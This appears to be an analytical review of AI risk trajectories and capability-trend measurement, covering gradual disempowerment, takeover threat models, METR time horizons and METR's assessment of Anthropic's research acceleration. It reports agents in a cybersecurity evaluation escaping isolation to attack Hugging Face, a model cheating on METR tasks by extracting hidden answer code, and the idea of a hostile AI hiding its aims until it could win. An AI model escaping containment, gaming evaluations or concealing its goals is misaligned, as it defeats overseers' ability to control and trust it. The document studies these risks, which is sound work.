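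Their main example is software that searches other software for flaws. Such tools have outperformed human experts for years and anyone can download them, yet they have made computers safer, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. In biology, an attacker with good instructions from an AI system still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and governments can make these harder to get.

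Most defenders are ordinary organisations that adopt new technology slowly, which delays AI's defensive uses as well as its other benefits. Suppose attackers start using a new capability within a month, and hospitals need two years to install a defence against it. Hospitals would be vulnerable for at least 23 months. If another capability of this kind reaches attackers every year, the vulnerable periods overlap, and hospitals are always vulnerable to at least one of these capabilities. For attacks of this type, slow adoption can make harm grow faster.

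Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they note that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved. They also estimate that the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, is a few months at most, which is very little time for an organisation that takes two years to act.

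Laboratories can also use a model before they sell it to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but this attack began in a test, so slow adoption by customers could not have delayed it.

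One possible answer is that agents able to reach outside computers already count as deployed, and that better engineering would have contained them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its developers intend. They add that such control doesn't seem particularly hard. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that control is harder than they thought, at least for developers in a hurry. The attack is less relevant to their argument about jobs and economic growth, which they say readers can accept without accepting their argument about safety.

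### How small harms can end in sudden failure

Even slow adoption of AI could end badly if every small harm leaves society a little weaker. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued this in 2025, contrasting accumulative risk with the decisive risk most earlier writers had in mind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes and then criticises her "perfect storm" scenario, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, declining trust, economic instability and violations of rights. Each of these is less severe than an AI takeover, but together they weaken political and economic systems, leaving them less able to absorb the next shock, until the damage spreads from one system to another and society collapses.

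A simple example shows how steady erosion can end in sudden collapse. Ten institutions share a workload of 100 units, so each carries 10. Each can carry up to 15 at first, but small harms reduce that limit by one unit a year. If one institution fails, the other nine take over its work and carry 11.1 units each. After three years the limit is 12, so they can manage. After four years it is 11, so they fail too. The same shock now causes ten failures instead of one, even though the limit has fallen at a constant rate.

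Measuring spare capacity would have revealed the danger before the collapse, because it shrank every year while the number of failures looked normal. Spare capacity is much harder to measure in real institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar quantity, the "capability-control gap", which is the difference between what AI systems can do and what institutions can monitor, restrain or interrupt. The paper warns that neither capability nor control has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still be more than sufficient.

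In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures have mostly served human interests because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. In the process they describe, employers replace workers and then managers, AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and officials hand decisions to systems that run the state efficiently without democratic participation. No AI system has to plan a takeover for this to happen, since each decision to hand over more work may look sensible to whoever makes it.

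The abrupt change in this process is in whether people can still reverse it, and there may be no collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep the right to overrule it, an alternative to it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A society could lose these one at a time, with little change in daily life, and discover the loss only when it tried to use them.

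### Public resistance and its limits

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks these scenarios treat people as onlookers. Both include many feedback loops, but he argues that they all increase the danger. He blames this on a kind of social theory that focuses on systems and neglects conflict.

Jedlička draws on many historical examples of people fighting back against new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks that the professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He expects AI to divide people politically, with those who depend on it for work or companionship defending it and those who feel it limits their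 freedom opposing it.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has strong protections for workers and may absorb job losses better than the United States, while China's government can restrict AI more tightly. He thinks such different institutions make it unlikely that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

He mainly proposes that people may act before the technology arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of extremely advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect AI's development. If he is right, resistance can begin before harm is visible, which matters a lot in a case like the ten institutions, where little harm is visible until it is too late.

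Resistance also has to be strong enough. If people rebuild half a unit of each institution's capacity every year, the point at which one failure brings down the other nine moves from the fourth year to the eighth. They avoid that point only if their rebuilding matches the rate at which AI erodes capacity before the margin runs out. Jedlička shows that people usually resist, but not that they resist enough, and he says that the direct impact of the Luddites and the threshing-machine riots was often short-lived.

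Historical resistance may also be a poor guide to a society in which AI does most of the work. Strikes succeed because employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues describe workers gradually losing that power, and expect AI-assisted security forces to contain any revolt. People would therefore have the most influence early on, when they have the least reason to use it. National differences may shrink too if countries that give AI more authority outcompete those that don't. Jedlička discusses how early technical choices become hard to undo, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled which railway track width would prevail. He treats this as a reason to expect many different futures, but it also helps to explain how disempowerment could become permanent.

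The critique succeeds against the idea of a smooth, unopposed slide. It is less informative about the probability of catastrophe, because Jedlička does not specify when resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, that conflict over AI could turn violent, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. Adding conflict to these scenarios therefore makes harm develop less smoothly, and may make it lower or higher.

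### How a single event could be decisive

Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of an abrupt catastrophe. In his terms, a project or an AI system has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead is large enough to let it dominate the world completely. Whether it gets one depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. Suppose the leading developer is always six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. A six-month lead that would matter little at the slower pace could then be enough to overpower everyone else.

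Harm can also rise much faster than capability when an attack or accident has to get past several obstacles. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a catastrophe as a sequence of six transitions. A dangerous process has to have real effects, spread widely, survive attempts to stop it and grow into a catastrophe for civilisation. Efforts to preserve or rebuild society then have to fail, and that failure has to lead to a permanent loss. They do not assign probabilities to the transitions, but a calculation with made-up numbers is instructive. If each has a 40% chance and the chances are independent, the whole sequence has a 0.4% chance. If better AI raises each chance to 80%, the whole sequence has a 26% chance. Doubling all six chances makes the catastrophe 64 times as likely. (Blocking any one of the transitions completely would prevent it, at least by that route.)

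In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a reason to think that several such chances might jump at once. Developers train a system to behave well in situations they can check. At some point, he argued, its problem-solving skills may start to work across many new fields while its good behaviour does not carry over, a sudden change he called a "sharp left turn". Skills carry over because plans based on false beliefs tend to fail in any field, which exposes the mistakes. Nothing similar corrects a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Soares compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but the intelligence it produced later let them reach the Moon and invent contraception.

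The researcher Quintin Pope objected in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Evolution could pass on only genes, so almost everything an individual learned died with them. Once culture let people build on what earlier generations had learned, progress became far faster than evolution had been. AI developers already train systems directly on vast amounts of accumulated knowledge, so on Pope's account AI has no similar speed-up still to come. His argument weakens the comparison with evolution, but part of Soares's worry doesn't depend on that comparison. A much more capable system will face situations that its developers have never tested, and its good behaviour in tested situations is limited evidence of how it will behave in new ones.

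### Whether smaller failures would give warning

Those who expect a gradual path argue that smaller failures would come before a catastrophe. Even weak AI systems with bad goals would try harmful things, but they would do them badly and get caught. Criminals would use AI clumsily before they used it skilfully. Developers and governments would learn from each failure.

The six transitions give a rough estimate of how many warnings would come before the first complete catastrophe. A warning here is an event that has real effects and spreads widely but stops before the end of the sequence. If each transition has a 40% probability, there are on average 38 warnings, compared with about 1.4 if each has an 80% probability. Society therefore gets many chances to learn if AI improves slowly while it is still weak, but very few if the probabilities jump from low to high, as Soares feared.

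This calculation assumes that systems act regardless of their chance of success. A system with hostile aims might instead wait until it could win, as Yudkowsky argued to Christiano, and so give no warning during the period when failed attempts would otherwise be most common. But this would suppress every warning only if all such systems judged their own chances well. Developers run a huge number of copies of many different models, and some of those copies would probably act too early. Human criminals have even less reason to wait until AI can help them cause a catastrophe.

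A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* treats the attack on Hugging Face as a test of Europe's reporting rules. It finds that the duty to report has important limitations, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose. It also discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public after it, so outsiders could not have used them to prepare for the July attack.

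History offers some reassurance that institutions eventually respond. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) reviews large changes from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons and the internet, and concludes that societies absorbed all of them into new institutions, although this took decades for the printing press. Jedlička warns against drawing too much comfort from such records, because only survivors can write them.

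Makrehchi also proposes five tests of whether AI is still following a normal path: whether simple trends still predict performance, whether AI improves itself without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether labour markets, schools and laws can adapt within years. Some of these tests would give earlier warning than others. In the example of the ten institutions, recorded harm stays low for three years, so a regulator could easily conclude that audits were working. The tests of self-improvement and resource limits could show a change before any harm occurred, but mostly to people inside the laboratories.

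### Four combinations of capability and harm

Capability and harm can each grow gradually or steeply, so there are four combinations. The table describes one scenario for each, with the signs institutions might see beforehand.

| | Harm grows gradually | Harm grows steeply |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability grows gradually** | AI spreads through workplaces over decades, and accidents, fraud and job losses rise a little each year. Institutions see the harm itself while it is still small. | Small harms use up the spare capacity of courts, banks and public agencies until an ordinary shock brings down many of them. Beforehand, institutions see longer backlogs and thinner reserves but few outright failures. |
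| **Capability grows steeply** | A laboratory's systems improve enormously within months, but the laboratory keeps control of them and firms adopt them slowly. Its staff see the jump in internal tests. Outsiders see little until the systems are on sale. | A system's skills suddenly extend to many new fields, its good behaviour does not, and it gains a decisive advantage. Laboratory staff may see faster research and a few strange failures in tests. Outsiders may see nothing. |

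When capability grows gradually, statistics on harm look much the same for years whether society is coping or heading for a collapse. Signs of lost capacity, such as a fall in the number of people who can still do a job when the AI system is unavailable, would distinguish the two earlier. When capability grows steeply, outsiders would need access to the laboratories' internal tests and incident records to assess the risk, and even these might not show whether a system would stay under control.

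The same kind of harm can grow gradually at some times and sharply at others. Attacks on hospitals might rise slowly while AI gives criminals modest help, surge when a much better tool becomes widely available, and fall once hospitals have installed defences.

Harm can jump even when capability doesn't change. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. A false rumour that criminals had used AI to break into a bank's accounts could have the same effect, even if no AI system were capable of such a break-in.

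## Capability trends on public tests

Capability is easier to measure than harm because researchers can give every new model the same tasks and compare the scores. Most public scores indicate that progress sped up in 2024. The gradual and sharp views of AI risk differ over whether progress will continue at this faster rate or keep speeding up.

### How to test for acceleration

An upward bend in a chart of test scores is weak evidence of acceleration. A curve with more parameters can fit past scores more closely than a straight line, even if the bend is only noise. Researchers therefore set aside the latest scores, fit each candidate curve to the earlier ones, and compare how well the curves predict the scores they set aside.

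Suppose the best models score 10, 20 and 31 points in three successive years. A quadratic curve fits all three scores exactly, while the best straight line narrowly misses them. For the next two years, the quadratic predicts 43 and 56, and the line predicts about 41 and 52. Researchers usually measure the error of such predictions by squaring the misses, averaging them and taking the square root, which gives large misses more weight. If the actual scores are 42 and 52, the line's error is 0.5 points and the quadratic's is 2.9. The quadratic does worse because it extends the extra point of growth in the third year, which was noise, into later years.

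### Epoch's study of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applies this test to four measures of capability. Two are the ECI and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

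To put models that took different tests on one scale, Epoch estimated an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty d and a sharpness k for each question. The chance of a correct answer is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − d))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If k = 1, a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

The table lists the eight curves Epoch compared, from slowest to fastest growth, and shows what each means for METR's time horizon. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. "Growth rate" means doublings per year.

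| Curve | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant doubling time |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | A constant doubling time for each kind of model |
| A line with at most one bend | A constant doubling time that may change once |
| A line plus a logarithmic term | A growth rate that keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | A growth rate that rises by the same amount every year |
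| Power law | A growth rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | A growth rate that rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | An infinite horizon at a finite date |

For each measure, Epoch fitted every curve to the data up to a starting date between January 2024 and January 2025, and predicted the later scores. It then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

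More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One version included only record-setting models, and another interpolated a daily value between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four. Epoch also removed individual observations or blocks of days to see whether a different curve would fit best.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. At about the same time, developers also began using more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning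 (training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores). Epoch can't say which of these changes caused the acceleration.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. This may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. If so, part of the acceleration elsewhere depends on how developers train and run their models. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

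The winning pair of lines describes one past acceleration. Because each line is straight, the pair does not support the idea that doubling times are still shrinking. It also relies on hindsight, since nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before they existed. Several of the curves that keep steepening predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

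### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024

According to Epoch AI's impact report for 2025, the ECI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In one analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. In another, it found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

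Reasoning models have improved at a nearly constant pace. The record score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A small change in pace could still have gone undetected, because the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate.

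Because intelligence has no natural unit, a straight line on the ECI scale need not mean exponential growth in anything useful. Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every 7.5 months and 14 points a year means one every 4.3 months, both close to METR's own estimates for the periods before and after the change. The two measures are not independent evidence, though, because both depend heavily on coding and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

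### How METR measures a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve, as in the formula above, to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people an hour, though the model itself may take more or less time.

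The table shows the main values. Those up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information. The last column is calculated from the rounded values, using a 40-hour work week.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
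|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one work week | 4.0 months |

Progress clearly sped up after o1, but the later rows of the table are much less certain. Lee points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value was 5 hours, the last two doubling times would be 8.1 and 2.3 months, which looks like a slowdown followed by rapid growth. If it was 66 hours, the horizon rose extremely fast until February and then fell. METR also changed its tasks between the last two rows, so they are only roughly comparable.

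Estimates of the overall doubling time depend on where the trend starts. Ziegler and colleagues found about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, after adding tasks, METR (2026) calculated 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI found that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months. After METR's November update, Faisal reported about 3.6 months. A later starting date excludes the slower years but also leaves fewer models, so individual errors matter more.

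### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR warned in May 2026 that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks well above and below that length. In the original data, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The fitted curve is symmetrical, so a model should complete about 20% of tasks five times as long as its 50% horizon. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, those tasks would take people 80 hours, but the longest task in the suite took about 30. METR had also measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

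Small choices in the analysis matter more with so few hard tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of 50% horizons by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or just over a month of progress if horizons double every four months.

Some models also cheat. In June, METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

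METR's human completion times have problems too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of its researchers' peers. He also quotes METR's acknowledgment that its tasks differ from real work in that a computer can score them, they don't involve other agents, and few involve limited resources or serious consequences for a single mistake. If METR's human times were all twice too long, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the percentage error grew with task length. That could well happen, because METR estimated most of its longest times instead of measuring them. If its times were correct for short tasks but twice too long for the longest ones, the trend would show one extra doubling for recent models.

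METR has since tried to fix some of these problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on some capabilities was still exponential, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

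These results support Epoch's caution that the acceleration may be limited to tasks with checkable answers. They do not show whether judgement is also improving quickly from a lower level. To find out, METR would need to score several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks. Naam argues from company data that horizons on real research tasks are much shorter than on METR's tasks and are growing more slowly.

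### When one model looks like a break in the trend

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, shows how hard it is to recognise an acceleration as it happens. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it looked like six months of progress in two. When outside analysts converted the result to Epoch's scale, Mythos was roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind the best models from other companies, so part of its faster progress may have been catching up. (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines AECI's later rise.)

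Todd also thought that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not repeat with every model. He considered this and chance more likely explanations than recursive self-improvement. He suggested watching Mythos's horizon at 80% success, which he expected to be about six hours if the jump was real. In Naam's version of METR's chart, it is four hours. That is below Todd's estimate but about four times the figure he gave for Opus 4.6, so it doesn't settle whether the jump was real.

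### One model, two scores

The test set-up can make progress look sharper than it is. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. The model needs a harness, software that passes it information about the environment, manages its memory and carries out its actions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter.

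If the best earlier model had scored 30% with the Standard harness, Astra's like-for-like gain would be 33 points, but a chart that used Astra's higher score would show a gain of 70 points. Comparisons between models therefore need the same harness. For safety, the higher score can be more relevant, because a criminal would use the best harness available. A better harness can also give users a sudden, real jump in capability without any new training.

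Even with a fixed set-up, steady progress can look like a surge on any single test, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Under the formula for P with k = 1, a model that starts three units below a test's difficulty and improves by one unit every three months would score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Most of the gain comes in the middle. This effect is also part of the dispute over whether AI abilities emerge suddenly. Scores near the top of the range leave little room to measure further progress. OpenAI reports that Astra also scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, so neither test can now show whether later models are improving faster.

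### Telling constant from shrinking doubling times

Time horizons could follow either the exponential or the superexponential curve from the first section, but with the first doubling taking four months instead of a year. On the superexponential curve, each doubling still takes 10% less time than the last.

| Time from start | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
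| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.03 |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 10-fold | 1.3 |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 51-fold | 2.3 |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 415-fold | 6.5 |

The two projections differ by only 3% after six months, the period Epoch used to compare its curves, and by a factor of 1.3 after a year. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its best estimate, and the projections would take almost two years to differ by that much. METR's interval for the earlier Opus 4.5 was tighter, with a top 2.3 times the estimate, but even that gap would take a year and a half to appear. Averaging over several models reduces some of the error, but it cannot remove errors from shared tasks, such as a wrong estimate of how long a task takes humans, which affects every model.

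A small mistake about the starting rate can also look like acceleration. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the figure Faisal reports, gives tenfold growth in a year, the same as the curve with a shrinking doubling time. The two clearly separate only in the second year, by the end of which growth is about 100-fold at the constant rate and 415-fold with the shrinking doubling time.

If Astra's horizon was one work week in September 2026, a constant four-month doubling time gives eight weeks by September 2027 and 64 weeks by September 2028. Shrinking doubling times give ten weeks by the first date and 415 weeks, or about eight years of work, by the second. METR could not realistically time people on eight-year projects, so the 50% horizon may become impossible to measure just as the two projections diverge. The 80% horizon is more useful for telling them apart because it is shorter, and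 METR could keep measuring it with tasks that people finish in days or weeks.

The ECI could also help distinguish the two curves. If five points still correspond to one doubling, the constant curve adds 15 points in each of the next two years, while the shrinking curve adds about 17 in the first year and 27 in the second. Scores for today's best models are uncertain by about three points either way, which would hide the difference in the first year but not in the second.

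Annual gains of 14 or 15 ECI points until late 2028 would suggest a constant rate of progress if the time horizons METR measures were still doubling about every four months. A second-year gain well above 20 points would suggest that doubling times are shrinking, especially if METR found several successive doublings on the same tasks, each shorter than the last. This evidence would need to come from more than one developer, because a single company's gains might only show that it was catching up. If ECI growth fell back to 6 or 8 points a year and horizons again took seven months or more to double, the fast period since 2024 would look like a temporary effect of reasoning models.

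Another one-off improvement like reasoning models could still be mistaken for doubling times that keep shrinking. Scores would jump and then follow a steeper line, which for the first year or so would look much like a curve that was still bending. Researchers could distinguish the two only by waiting to see whether the new line stayed straight. Scores on WeirdML and METR's judgement tasks would help show how general the change was, since a faster trend there would be harder to explain by training on problems with checkable answers.

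## Measurements of AI research automation inside the laboratories

Public tests cover only the models that companies release. Laboratory staff use new models months before release, often to help build the next generation, so if AI is speeding up AI research, the evidence should appear first in the companies' internal records. Outsiders saw little of those records until the second half of 2026. METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Published figures from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks suggest that their models can reliably handle only short pieces of research.

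### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether bottlenecks would stop it. They published their assessment on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the small news site Bot Mutiny, puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

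According to METR's list, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and compute, headcounts, code volumes, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. It worked entirely from these records and interviews, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

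The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

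*dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026), puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. That implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. If an AECI point is worth the same as an ECI point, and five points still correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, the doubling time for Anthropic's models has fallen from about four months to two.

Much of the case for a lasting acceleration depends on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. thezvi notes that if only public models are counted, Anthropic's scores could have jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. The internal models scored too well for that explanation.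 Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

### How much the estimate depends on method

METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty varies. When METR changed such choices, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate of progress, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, Anthropic would have made between 13 months and almost three years of progress in the past year.

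When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

A small error in the baseline could account for much of this difference. If Anthropic had been gaining 20 points a year before October 2025 instead of 15, its current rate of 29 would be only about 1.45 times as fast. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration. It might also be understating the acceleration, because Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation and leave the newest models little room to improve their scores.

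The shape of the curve is uncertain too. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and this also fit the data quite well. In round numbers, that means 25 points a year plus a one-time jump of about 4, so the gain is still 29 points in the first year but only 25 in the second.

Todd suggested that Mythos had a one-off increase in compute, which would fit such a jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that leaked information placed Mythos in a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. But compute is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, because METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

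### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The reasoning, as Rodriguez outlines it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

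Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that staff tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR published its assessment. The doubling in pace that came with reasoning models in 2024 happened mostly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once. On this account, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

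OpenAI's faster rate also lasted, and it began before AI agents were good enough at research to have caused it. This weakens the argument that only AI assistance could explain a lasting acceleration. METR may have seen evidence that distinguishes AI assistance from a delayed benefit of reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell. They could learn more from OpenAI's future scores. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should speed up again as its own agents improve, but the reinforcement learning explanation gives no reason to expect a second acceleration.

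Spending is another possible cause of the acceleration. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by Garicano and Imas in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This could be consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on researchers, data and experiments.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Its findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

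According to Bot Mutiny, the main omissions are key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the AECI trend, but not METR's main grounds for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. They also lack the estimates of software progress needed to apply the feedback equation to Anthropic.

The omitted analysis of bottlenecks matters because it bears on whether progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would prevent further progress within the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it is not confident in its current view. Another expert with the same records might reach a different conclusion.

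Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to hide particular training methods, but probably a weaker one for hiding aggregate figures, such as the growth rate of software efficiency. Rivals might still use those figures to decide where to invest.

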